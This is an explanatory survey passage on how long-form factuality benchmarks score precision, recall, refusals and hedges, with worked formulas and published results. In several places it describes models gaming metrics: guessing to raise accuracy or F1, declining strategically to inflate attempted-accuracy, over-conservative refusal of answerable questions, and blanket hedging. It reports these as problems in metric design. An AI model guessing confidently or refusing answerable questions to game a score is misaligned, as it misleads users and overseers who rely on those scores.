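Min and colleagues' annotators had a stricter rule for trivia. One biography credited the singer Ylona Garcia with an appearance in a programme that Wikipedia didn't connect with her, and added that the programme was a TV show. The annotators marked the second fact as irrelevant because it only mattered if the first was true. The published percentages imply that irrelevant facts counted against the model. If they had been excluded, PerplexityAI, which often copied unrelated search results, would have scored about 85% instead of 71.5%. The automatic version of FActScore labels facts only as true or false, so it can't penalise facts that are true but irrelevant.

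*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) leaves the precision score as it is and adds a separate judgment of how helpful the answer is. An answer full of irrelevant facts would have high precision but low helpfulness. This seems better than a relevance filter like SAFE's, which can wrongly drop a relevant claim from the precision score.

### When true claims add up to something false

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes biographies that mix up people with the same name. One paragraph presents facts about different men called Dick Hanley as if they were about one man. A program that checks each fact separately may find some of them on one Hanley's page and the rest on another's, and give the paragraph a perfect score.

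The paper's fix, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then checks all the facts in a group against one person in the source. Suppose six of ten facts fit one Hanley and four fit the other. The ordinary score could be 100%, but D-FActScore would be 60% if the checker uses the first man's page.

This works for confused identities, but true claims can mislead in other ways. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm that he won and that he has this reputation, but neither fact shows that the win strengthened his reputation. VeriScore and ElementCheck can keep such a sentence as a single claim. But long claims are harder to verify, because a search may find evidence for each part and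 none for the connection between them.

The connection can also span several sentences. A report might truthfully state that a minister met a developer and that the developer received a building permit. If it puts the meeting first, readers will suspect a favour, even if the permit came a year earlier. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from deceptive stories like this, in which every individual statement is true. Both claim-by-claim checkers and judge models that read the whole text were vulnerable to them.

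FactReasoner wouldn't necessarily catch the misleading permit story. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, it links claims to evidence and pieces of evidence to each other, but it does not link claims to other claims. To catch the problem, a checker would need to extract the implied order of events as a separate claim ("the developer received the permit after the meeting") and check that too.

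### Every claim counts the same

If an answer about a painkiller makes 20 claims and only one is false, it scores 95%, whether the error is the maximum daily dose or the year the drug went on sale.

Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every claim has equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, repeats this assumption. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they satisfy the method's assumptions reasonably well. This is a fair defence of equal weighting for biographies, where few errors are dangerous, but it doesn't apply to medical or legal answers.

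One could give each claim $i$ a weight $w_i$ for the harm an error would do:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over supported claims}}{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over all claims}}$$

If the dose has a weight of 10 and the other 19 claims each have a weight of 1, the answer with the wrong dose scores 19/29, or 66%. The answer with the wrong year scores 28/29, or 97%. But someone has to choose the weights, and choosing 10 for the dose is as arbitrary as giving half a point for a partial answer.

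A simpler option is to count serious errors separately, as OpenAI did when it reported the share of ChatGPT responses with a major incorrect claim. Graders still have to agree on what counts as major, but they don't have to decide how much worse a wrong drug dose is than a wrong date.

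## How can a score count what a free-form answer leaves out?

An answer that states one safe fact and stops gets a perfect precision score. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example. A user asked why English was not the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no official language at the federal level. That was true at the time, so the answer had a precision of 100%, even though it didn't give the reason the user had asked for.

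For a list question, recall would show how much an answer leaves out. But an open question has no agreed list of everything worth saying, so researchers have to guess how many facts a good answer contains, compile a list of facts from other texts, or choose subjects for which a complete list exists.

### Guessing how many facts to expect

F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted, replaces the missing list with a number, $K$. If $S$ of an answer's $C$ claims have support, precision is $S/C$ as before, and

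$$\text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 if no claim is supported. For example, an answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8. Its recall is 1 at $K = 20$ but 0.375 at $K = 64$, so its F1@K drops from 0.89 to 0.51.

The choice of $K$ can also reverse a ranking:

| Answer | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
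| 10 claims, all supported | 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 30 claims, 24 supported | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The short answer scores higher only if $K$ is below 12.5, although it has no unsupported claims and the long one has six.

A high $K$ also rewards guessing. As long as $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$, and an extra claim raises the score on average if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.51, a 26% chance is enough. Suppose the long answer gains ten more claims, four of them supported. Its precision drops from 0.8 to 0.7, but at $K = 64$ its F1@K rises from 0.51 to 0.54. At $K = 20$ it would fall from 0.89 to 0.82. Extra claims are also likely to be doubtful. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that accuracy declines in longer texts mainly because models run out of facts they know.

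Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, separately for each kind of question. This gave 11 for ordinary chatbot requests and 32 for LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that call for long answers. $K$ therefore depends on which models are tested, and adding a few wordy ones would lower the recall of the other models' short answers. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is never higher than the median number of all claims. A training method called FactAlign used $K = 100$ on LongFact. When Amatya and colleagues re-tested it, the answers had about 46 claims each, so even an answer of that length with no unsupported claims would have scored about 0.63.

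One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged 9 sentences and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower recall of shorter answers, but say it is debatable whether longer answers are always better.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats $K$ as the number of supported facts that a user wants. That seems the most sensible reading, but then $K$ should vary from question to question. Liu and colleagues object that a fixed $K$ can overstate coverage for simple questions and understate it for complex ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and reports the plain number of supported claims, which lets readers apply a $K$ of their own. (It also objects that recall can exceed 1, but the cap in the formula prevents that.)

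Neither F1@K nor a plain count measures whether the reader needs the claims. The answer about English could have reached any $K$ by listing the number of English speakers in each state.

### Checking an answer against a list of facts

A grader with a list of reference facts can see which ones an answer leaves out, but needs a reliable way to decide whether the answer covers a given fact. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) addresses this problem. It takes the list as given and uses the ordinary definition of recall.

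As with the items of a list answer, matching words is not enough. An answer about European film directors might refer to Federico Fellini only as "Il Maestro", or mention a "Bergman Jr." who is not Ingmar Bergman. LongRecall works as follows:

1. It splits the answer into facts at the same level of detail as the reference, and replaces pronouns with names.
2. For each reference fact, it finds facts in the answer with similar wording. A language model then decides whether any of them, alone or together, imply the reference fact.
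3. If they don't, it looks for facts with a similar meaning and asks the model again.
4. If that fails too, it counts the reference fact as missing.

Ardestani and colleagues tested this on answers to questions from QAMPARI, RoMQA and ExpertQA, which has specialist questions with prose answers. They compared each method's decisions with those of Llama 3.3 70B, which had agreed well with their own judgments on smaller samples. The F1 scores below measure how well each method recognised covered facts, not the quality of the answers.

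| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| One prompt with all the facts (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall (Qwen 2.5 32B) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

LongRecall works well on lists but much less well on prose. On ExpertQA, the Qwen version recognised only 44% of the covered facts, and 74% of its matches were right. It therefore found only about 60% as many covered facts as Llama did, and recall scores based on it would be too low by about the same factor.

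The single prompt did badly partly because the model often matched a reference fact with itself instead of with something in the answer. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, got better results with a single prompt when they measured how much of the relevant content of several source texts an answer covered. In 50 cases they inspected by hand, the single prompt was fully correct in 88%. A method that compared answers to questions about the texts was fully correct in 66%, and one that compared individual facts in 48%. Their data were different and their best single-prompt version used Llama 4, so how well a single prompt works probably depends a lot on the model and on the length of the lists.

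Dejl and colleagues also found that the score depends on the method. On 500 questions from Reddit, gpt-oss-120b's answers covered 83% of the relevant facts when measured with the single prompt and 71% when measured with the question-based method. They think the question-based method gave a lower score because it split the texts more finely.

The choice of reference texts can matter even more. Liu and colleagues compiled reference facts for 649 questions from the answers of four language models, keeping only facts that a web search supported. For another 447 questions, they took the facts from popular human answers on Reddit. GPT-4o had a recall of 77% on the first set of questions and 17% on the second. GPT-4o was one of the four models, but that explains little of the gap, because Qwen2.5-72B was not and its recall still fell from 64% to 16%. Part of the drop may be because the second set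 of questions was harder. A recall of 17% also doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o left out five sixths of what readers needed, because people on Reddit often make points that nobody else would think to include.

### Giving important facts more weight

LongRecall counts every reference fact equally, so whoever compiles the list decides which facts count. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much scores fall when an answer lacks its most important fact. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions and then removed the key fact from each answer. For questions with a single correct answer, such as how many planets the solar system has, the average FActScore barely changed, from 82.6% to 82.8%.

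Recall of the facts that GPT-4o labelled "vital" fell from 52% to 27%, while recall of all reference facts fell from 28% to 19%. The edits removed more than the key fact, since the average answer lost about a quarter of its claims. But the larger drop for vital facts suggests that the labels help detect what was missing.

*Beyond Precision* uses graded weights instead of a "vital" label. It also builds its own list of facts:

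1. Retrieve documents about the question from Wikipedia, the web or the dataset's own sources.
2. Have a language model extract separate facts from them, and merge duplicates.
3. Have a judge model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for *relevance* (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for *salience* (how central it is to the topic).
4. Rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight.
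5. Have a judge model decide which facts the answer covers.

If $r_k$ and $s_k$ are the rescaled ratings of fact $k$, its weight is $w_k = \alpha r_k + \beta s_k$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the influence of each rating. Weighted recall is then

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{sum of } w_k \text{ over covered facts}}{\text{sum of } w_k \text{ over all reference facts}}$$

Suppose the list for Marie Curie has four facts and $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Her two Nobel Prizes get top ratings and have a weight of 2 each, her birth in Warsaw has a weight of 1.25, and her sister's name has a weight of 0.5. An answer that omits only the sister's name has a weighted recall of 0.91, and one that omits only the physics prize has a weighted recall of 0.65. Unweighted recall is 0.75 for both.

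The paper tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 prompts from a set called LongForm. Unweighted recall was 3–11% for biographies, 4–9% for LongForm and 30–44% for LongFact. Models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. The paper also concludes that models generally have higher precision than recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall.

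The absolute figures are hard to believe. Precision on biographies was at most 14%, even though human annotators had given ChatGPT a FActScore of 58% in 2023. The answers contained roughly 30 to 40 claims each, but the retrieved documents yielded only about 11 reference facts, so many true claims probably had no reference fact to support them. Under the extraction instructions, the reference facts should also include "something unusual about the topic", which an ordinary biography could reasonably omit. The importance ratings might correct for this, but they come from a judge model, and the paper doesn't compare them with human ratings.

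An alternative is to give a fact more weight when more models mention it. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a group of expert models. Its weighted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgments, apparently based on only nine models. The weights may partly reflect how often a fact appears in training data rather than how much a reader needs it.

### Subjects with a complete record

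For some subjects, a program can derive every fact the score needs from records. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses timing data from Formula 1 races. Its benchmark has 7,253 strategic decisions from 157 races, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. For each decision, a program lists the facts that an explanation should contain. For a tyre strategy, these are the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the types of tyre and the finishing position.

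Six models explained a sample of 207 decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The prompt contained the race data, so the task didn't require memorized facts. A language model extracted claims from each explanation and a program checked them against the data. The table shows precision, recall and F1 as percentages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7 / 73.0 / 80.5 | 80.1 / 83.2 / 81.7 | 81.5 / 84.4 / 82.9 |
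| Grok 4.3 | 87.8 / 83.8 / 85.8 | 90.1 / 71.0 / 79.4 | 88.7 / 46.2 / 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 / 52.8 / 65.4 | 86.7 / 49.9 / 63.4 | 88.6 / 51.1 / 64.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.8 / 76.3 / 79.0 | 84.1 / 71.9 / 77.6 | 85.5 / 49.5 / 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 / 46.9 / 59.8 | 84.5 / 45.1 / 58.8 | 85.5 / 48.3 / 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.0 / 42.0 / 55.5 | 86.3 / 47.3 / 61.1 | 85.0 / 49.3 / 62.4 |

Ranking the models by F1, which counts coverage as well as precision, changes their order in every language. In Spanish and Portuguese, Claude has the lowest precision and the highest F1. Santillana's headline result, that Grok is the most precise model but comes last by F1, holds only in Portuguese. There, Grok leads GPT-5.5 by 0.1 points on precision, and the bottom five models are within about four points of each other on F1. In English, Grok has the highest F1, but a content filter blocked about a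 third of the questions for Grok and DeepSeek, so their results are not fully comparable with the others.

Precision varies by only 10 points across the table while recall varies by 42, so the F1 ranking is mostly a ranking by recall. A smaller test with weather forecasts showed the same pattern. In English and Spanish, DeepSeek had the lowest precision of the five models but the highest F1.

Santillana tested whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them, using an English prompt that told five of the models to state every fact the data supported. Average recall fell from 60% to 47%, and Grok's fell from 84% to 27%. Santillana concludes that the original prompt did not cause the low coverage. But it is odd for a model to state far fewer facts when told to state them all, and a fault in the scoring could produce the same pattern. Santillana reports that some earlier runs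 had counted failed claim extractions as zero, which reversed a ranking until a re-run with more careful settings fixed it. The Grok result would be worth checking by hand.

Even here, "complete" only means the list has every fact the program derives. Santillana chose those types of fact, and they all count equally. The list also doesn't help detect false claims of other types. One model named Verstappen as a driver's teammate and credited him with a swing in the title fight, but neither claim was in the data. It still got perfect precision because the extractor didn't look for such claims.

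### Is leaving something out untruthful?

One view is that recall isn't part of truthfulness and should have another name, such as "helpfulness", the term *Only Say What You Know* uses. An answer makes no false claim by leaving something out. Every answer also omits nearly everything that is true about its subject, so if omission were untruthful, an answer's truthfulness would depend on how much its reader wanted to know.

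Others think that a score for truth should include omissions. *Beyond Precision* describes recall as "an equally important dimension of factuality", and Santillana argues that precision is only half of what "faithful" should mean. One reason Dejl and colleagues give for measuring omissions is that in sensitive fields they can do as much harm as false statements. This is a good reason to measure them, but it doesn't make them untruthful, since an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction can still be entirely true.

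Their other reason is that a model can present only one side of a question when the evidence conflicts. This is a better argument for counting omissions as untruthful, because the reader is left with the false belief that all the evidence supports that side. A list of three of Switzerland's five neighbours misleads in the same way if the answer doesn't say that the list is incomplete.

However, recall doesn't distinguish misleading omissions from harmless ones. A summary of a drug's trials that leaves out the failures gives readers a false belief, and a biography of Curie that leaves out her sister doesn't, but the two could have the same recall. An expensive way to measure misleading omissions, which the second argument is about, would be to show people an answer, ask them what they now believe about the subject, and count the false beliefs that the missing facts would have corrected.

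Until someone does this, it seems best to report precision and recall separately. On the Spanish racing questions, Grok is the better choice for someone who wants as few unsupported claims as possible, and Claude is better for someone who wants the fullest account. The F1 scores, 79.4 and 81.7, don't show this difference because they combine precision and recall.

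## How should refusals and half-refusals be counted?

Precision is undefined for an answer that states nothing, so a benchmark that averages precision needs a rule for such answers. It can leave them out of the average, as FActScore does with biographies that a model declines to write. It can also score them as zero or, as TruthfulQA does, count them as fully truthful.

The rule for scoring empty answers can determine whether a training method appears to help or hurt. Amatya and colleagues re-tested FAITH, a training method meant to make models more factual, on 248 requests for information. The trained model mostly replied with a word or so, and VeriScore found no claims to check in most of these replies. The model's average precision was 0.101 with these empty answers scored as zero and 0.781 with them excluded. These two figures imply that only about 13% of the answers contained any claims,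 so counting the empty ones as truthful would have given 0.97. The untrained model, which made about 29 claims per answer, had a precision of 0.618 with empty answers scored as zero. FAITH therefore looks either much worse or much better than no training, depending on how empty answers are scored.

FAITH's empty answers were just very short, but the arithmetic is the same for refusals. Suppose a model writes ten biographies, with a precision of 0.9 for five famous people and 0.3 for five obscure ones. Its average is 0.6. If it declines to write about the obscure people, the average becomes:

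- 0.9 if the benchmark leaves refusals out,
- 0.45 if it scores them as zero,
- 0.95 if it counts them as truthful.

Scoring refusals as zero penalizes the model for declining, even though 70% of the claims it withheld would have been false. Excluding refusals means two models may be scored on different sets of people. Both problems are manageable if the benchmark also reports how many answers were empty.

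The training reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* avoids dividing by zero in another way, by adding 1 to the number of claims in the denominator. An empty answer then gets 0, an answer with one true claim gets 0.5, and one with 20 true claims gets 0.95, so the change also penalises short answers.

### Accuracy on attempted questions

SimpleQA counts refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model gets $c$ questions right and $i$ wrong and declines $a$, the benchmark's two main measures are

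$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+i+a} \qquad \text{accuracy on attempted questions} = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

Plain accuracy treats a refusal like a wrong answer. Accuracy on attempted questions ignores refusals, so a model can raise it by declining whenever it is unsure. SimpleQA also reports the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + a}$$

A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and a refusal adds 1, so a refusal counts half as much against this score as a wrong answer does.

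Amatya and colleagues used these measures on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after several kinds of training, including FAITH, FactGRPO (the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*) and an older method called FLAME. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | On attempted | F |
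|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 3.4% | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 3.2% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 5.2% | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FLAME has the highest accuracy on attempted questions because it declined more questions. FactGRPO has the highest F. It attempted 398 more questions than the untrained model, and got 18 more right and 380 more wrong. Few users would call that an improvement, but F rises because it penalizes an error only slightly more than a refusal.

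### Subtracting wrong answers

A benchmark can make errors more expensive by deducting points for them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this for 6,000 difficult questions in 42 subjects, including law, health and software. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. A judge model then gives each answer one of four grades, and the main score is

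$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $p$ is the number of partially correct answers. These are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference is "24.8". They earn nothing and cost nothing, just like refusals.

The four versions of Llama in the table would get net scores of −12.0, −8.5, −48.2 and −90.2. FactGRPO had the best F but would fall well behind the untrained model. A program that declined every question would score 0, higher than all four.

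Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation. When they published the benchmark in November 2025, a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among 36 models. They add that it is rare in practice, since even the most reluctant model attempted 42% of the questions. It is also arguably a minor flaw. Only three of the models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and someone who can't check answers to questions this hard may be better off without a model that is usually wrong.

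Today's models do much better. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that created the test, runs the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These scores are for a revised set of 3,000 questions and are not comparable with those from 2025.

The leaderboard also reports a *hallucination rate*:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

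This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, whereas the rates in earlier sections give the share of answers or statements that are false. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B with 8%. Of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21 correctly. Its net score and accuracy imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12 of those 21, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

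The model with the best net score can have such a high rate because the denominator shrinks as a model learns more. If a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40, its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although it makes the same 10 errors. The rate shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, but not how often a user will get a false one.

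This means that a model at the top of the leaderboard can slightly lower its score in the company's overall ranking by answering a question correctly instead of declining it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.04 in total. If it answered one of the nine declined questions correctly, it would earn 8.00 and 2.00, or 10.00. Using the net score as the component would avoid this drop.

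### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Every scoring rule implies a level of confidence at which answering starts to pay. Suppose a correct answer earns $r$ points, a wrong one $w$ and a refusal $s$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect $pr + (1-p)w$ points, which is more than $s$ if

$$p > \frac{s - w}{r - w}$$

| Rule | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answering pays above |
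|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| Refusals count as truthful | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Amatya and colleagues also re-tested the training method KnowRL. The points in the table are the part of its reward that depends on whether the answer is correct.

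Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the scoring in the first row is much of the reason models still make things up. Most benchmarks score by accuracy, so a guess can only help. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They compare two imaginary models that differ only in that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher on most benchmarks, so developers who optimise for those benchmarks will end up with a model like the guesser.

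They propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Setting $r = 1$, $s = 0$ and $w = -t/(1-t)$ in the formula above gives $p > t$. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

Accuracy scoring sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, which is a poor choice for almost any use. No single penalty is right for every use, because a wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm while a wrong drug dose may kill someone. A benchmark can therefore run the same questions at several confidence thresholds. A model that judges its own confidence well should decline more questions as the threshold rises.

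It also seems unfair to deduct points under a rule the model was never told about, so Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold in the instructions. This is better than asking the model to answer only if confident, because a model that is 60% sure can't tell from that request whether to answer. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it should answer. But a model may not follow the rule even when it is stated. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

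Large penalties also magnify the effect of grading mistakes. Suppose a judge model marks 2% of correct answers as wrong. A correct answer, worth 1 point, then has an expected score of 0.96 with a penalty of 1, but only 0.80 with a penalty of 9. When the penalty is large, it would be sensible for people to check the answers that the judge marked as wrong.

Another option is to leave the existing benchmarks alone and add separate tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think this is not enough, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. AA-Omniscience is a separate test, but it partly avoids this problem because it counts for 15% of a widely reported index.

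### Guessing the next item on a list

With lists, a model makes this decision again for every item, and F1 encourages it to keep guessing. F1 equals $2t/(n+R)$, where $t$ is the number of correct items in the answer, $n$ the number of items it states and $R$ the number on the reference list. Another item always adds 1 to the denominator, and with probability $p$ it adds 2 to the numerator. The expected new score is higher than the old one if

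$$\frac{2t + 2p}{n + R + 1} > \frac{2t}{n+R}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

So a guess raises expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, as with F1@K. Answer F names Germany and France and has an F1 of 4/7, or 0.57, so adding a third country raises expected F1 if its chance of being right is above 0.29. Suppose the model adds a country with a 30% chance of being right. F1 rises to 0.75 if the guess is right and falls to 0.50 if it is wrong, so expected F1 is 0.575, slightly more than before. But the added country is more likely to be wrong than right, and expected precision falls from 1 to 0.77.

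Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%. It is lowest for the models with the least knowledge. For answer E, which has an F1 of 0, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. The same rule holds for SimpleQA's F when a model replaces a refusal with a guess. The untrained Llama model had an F of 5.7%, so a guess raised its expected F if it had more than about a 2.9% chance of being right. FactGRPO's training led to 398 additional attempts and 18 more correct answers, or 4.5% of those attempts, which was enough to raise F.

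A score that gives more weight to precision raises the threshold for including a guess. For $F_\beta$, a guess raises the expected score if its probability $p$ of being right is above $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, answer F scores 0.77, so adding a country helps only if that country's chance of being right is above 0.62.

Another option is to apply the penalty from the previous section to each item. Each correct country earns a point and each false one costs a fixed number of points, which gives these totals for the Switzerland question:

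| | Answer | F1 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five neighbours | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | Three neighbours | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| C | All five and Slovenia | 0.91 | 4 | 2 |
| D | Two neighbours, two false | 0.44 | 0 | −4 |
| E | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | Two neighbours, unsure of the rest | 0.57 | 2 | 2 |

With a penalty of 3, a model should add a country only if it is at least 75% sure, however long its list already is. The refusal now ranks above D, whereas F1 ranks it well below D. The disadvantage is that questions with long lists contribute more points. Dividing each total by the number of items on the reference list would correct for that without changing the threshold.

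### Declining what the model knows

None of these scores shows whether a model that declined to answer could have answered correctly, because the refusal looks the same in both cases. Researchers have to estimate this in some other way.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, use the model's earlier behaviour. They train a model to admit ignorance and compare its answers before and after. A question that the earlier version answered correctly counts as known. They then calculate two scores:

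- *Over-conservativeness* is the share of known questions that the trained model declines.
- *Prudence* is calculated over the other questions, leaving out any that the trained model now gets right. It is the share of these that the model declines instead of answering wrongly.

Their honesty score combines the two:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\right)$$

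Suppose the earlier version got 60 of 100 questions right, and the trained one declines 6 of those 60, so its over-conservativeness is 0.10. Of the other 40, it gets 2 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 28, so its prudence is 28/38, or 0.74. Its honesty score is then 0.82. A model that declines everything and one that declines nothing both get 0.5. This is an advantage over the net score, on which a model that declines everything can rank near the top.

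The estimate of what a model knows is rough. A lucky guess by the earlier version makes a question count as known, and on yes-or-no questions a random guess is right half the time. For training, Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, and one of their methods treated the question as known only if enough of the answers were correct. This removes most lucky guesses, but not those the model repeats every time. The opposite error, counting a known question as unknown, is harder to detect. It happens when the earlier version declined a question it could have answered. Declining it again then counts as prudence, so a model that was too cautious from the start can get a good honesty score by staying that way.

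For a list, a tester could ask the model about the missing items directly. If the model that gave answer F replies that Austria borders Switzerland when asked about Austria alone, it arguably had more information than it listed. The test would also need false candidates, such as Belgium, to catch a model that answers yes to everything. Even then, recognising a country is easier than recalling it, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the model withheld Austria.

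The problem is easier when the model is supposed to answer only from documents. Song, Sim and colleagues propose Trust-Score for this setting in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024). A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Trust-Score's refusal component, called grounded refusal, is the average of two F1 scores, one for declining unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones.

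Unlike the honesty score, the grounded refusal score depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, so scores from different test sets are hard to compare. In the QAMPARI test, 705 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable from the documents. A model that declined every question would score 0.41, and one that answered every question would score 0.23. In ASQA, another set of questions that call for longer answers, only 338 of 948 were unanswerable. Declining every question there would score 0.26, and answering every question would score 0.39.

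Grounded refusal also measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. If the documents say nothing about Switzerland and a model lists all five neighbours from memory, Trust-Score treats the answer as an error, which would be a hallucination in the paper's terms. If the documents mention only Germany and France, the question counts as answerable. Naming just those two then counts as a complete answer, because Trust-Score compares answers only with the reference claims that the documents support.

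### Declining part of the question

Answer F's warning that its list is incomplete has no effect on its precision, recall or F1. A scorer who cares about whether readers are misled could give credit for the warning by counting omissions that an answer admits to for less than those it doesn't. B has two unadmitted omissions and F has three admitted ones. If admitted omissions count half as much in the F1 formula, F's score rises from 0.57 to 0.73, almost level with B's 0.75. But the scorer would also have to penalise unneeded warnings. Otherwise a model could end every list with "there may be others", even when it has named all five countries.

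Hedged items such as "and possibly Slovenia" raise a similar problem. If they received full credit when right and no penalty when wrong, a model could hedge everything. Scorers can avoid this by ignoring hedged items whether they are right or wrong. Numerical hedges can be checked more precisely. Some of the models that Yang and colleagues trained produce statements such as "I'm about 90% confident", and about nine in ten answers with that label should be correct.

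Some responses begin with a refusal but still give an answer, for example "I'm not able to say for certain, but it was George Washington." Yang and colleagues call such a response "loosely correct" if it contains the right answer. They count it as correct when calculating accuracy but as a refusal when calculating prudence. If the name were wrong, they would still count the response as a refusal, and so as prudent, even though it suggested a false answer.

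Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) show in *MARO* how much the treatment of such responses can matter. They built a system that answers questions about 245 Korean policy reports in several steps, and compared it with a simple one that retrieves passages and answers at once. The reports did not contain the answers to 10 of the 100 questions. They sorted the responses into clean refusals, answers and *hedges*, in which the system states that evidence is missing but still gives related information, such as a figure for a different year.

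The table shows the first of three runs. "Balanced score" is the average of the share of unanswerable questions that a system declined and the share of answerable questions that it didn't decline. This score is not from the paper.

| System | Unanswerable: refused / hedged / answered | Answerable: refused / hedged / answered | Balanced score if hedges are answers | Balanced score if hedges are refusals |
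|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| MARO with a refusal check | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| MARO with a refusal check and wider search | 8 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 5 / 78 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Simple system | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

MARO ranks last or first depending on how one counts its hedges. With only ten unanswerable questions, the small differences in the last column mean little, but the change from 0.50 to 0.94 comes from forcing three kinds of response into two categories, not from chance.

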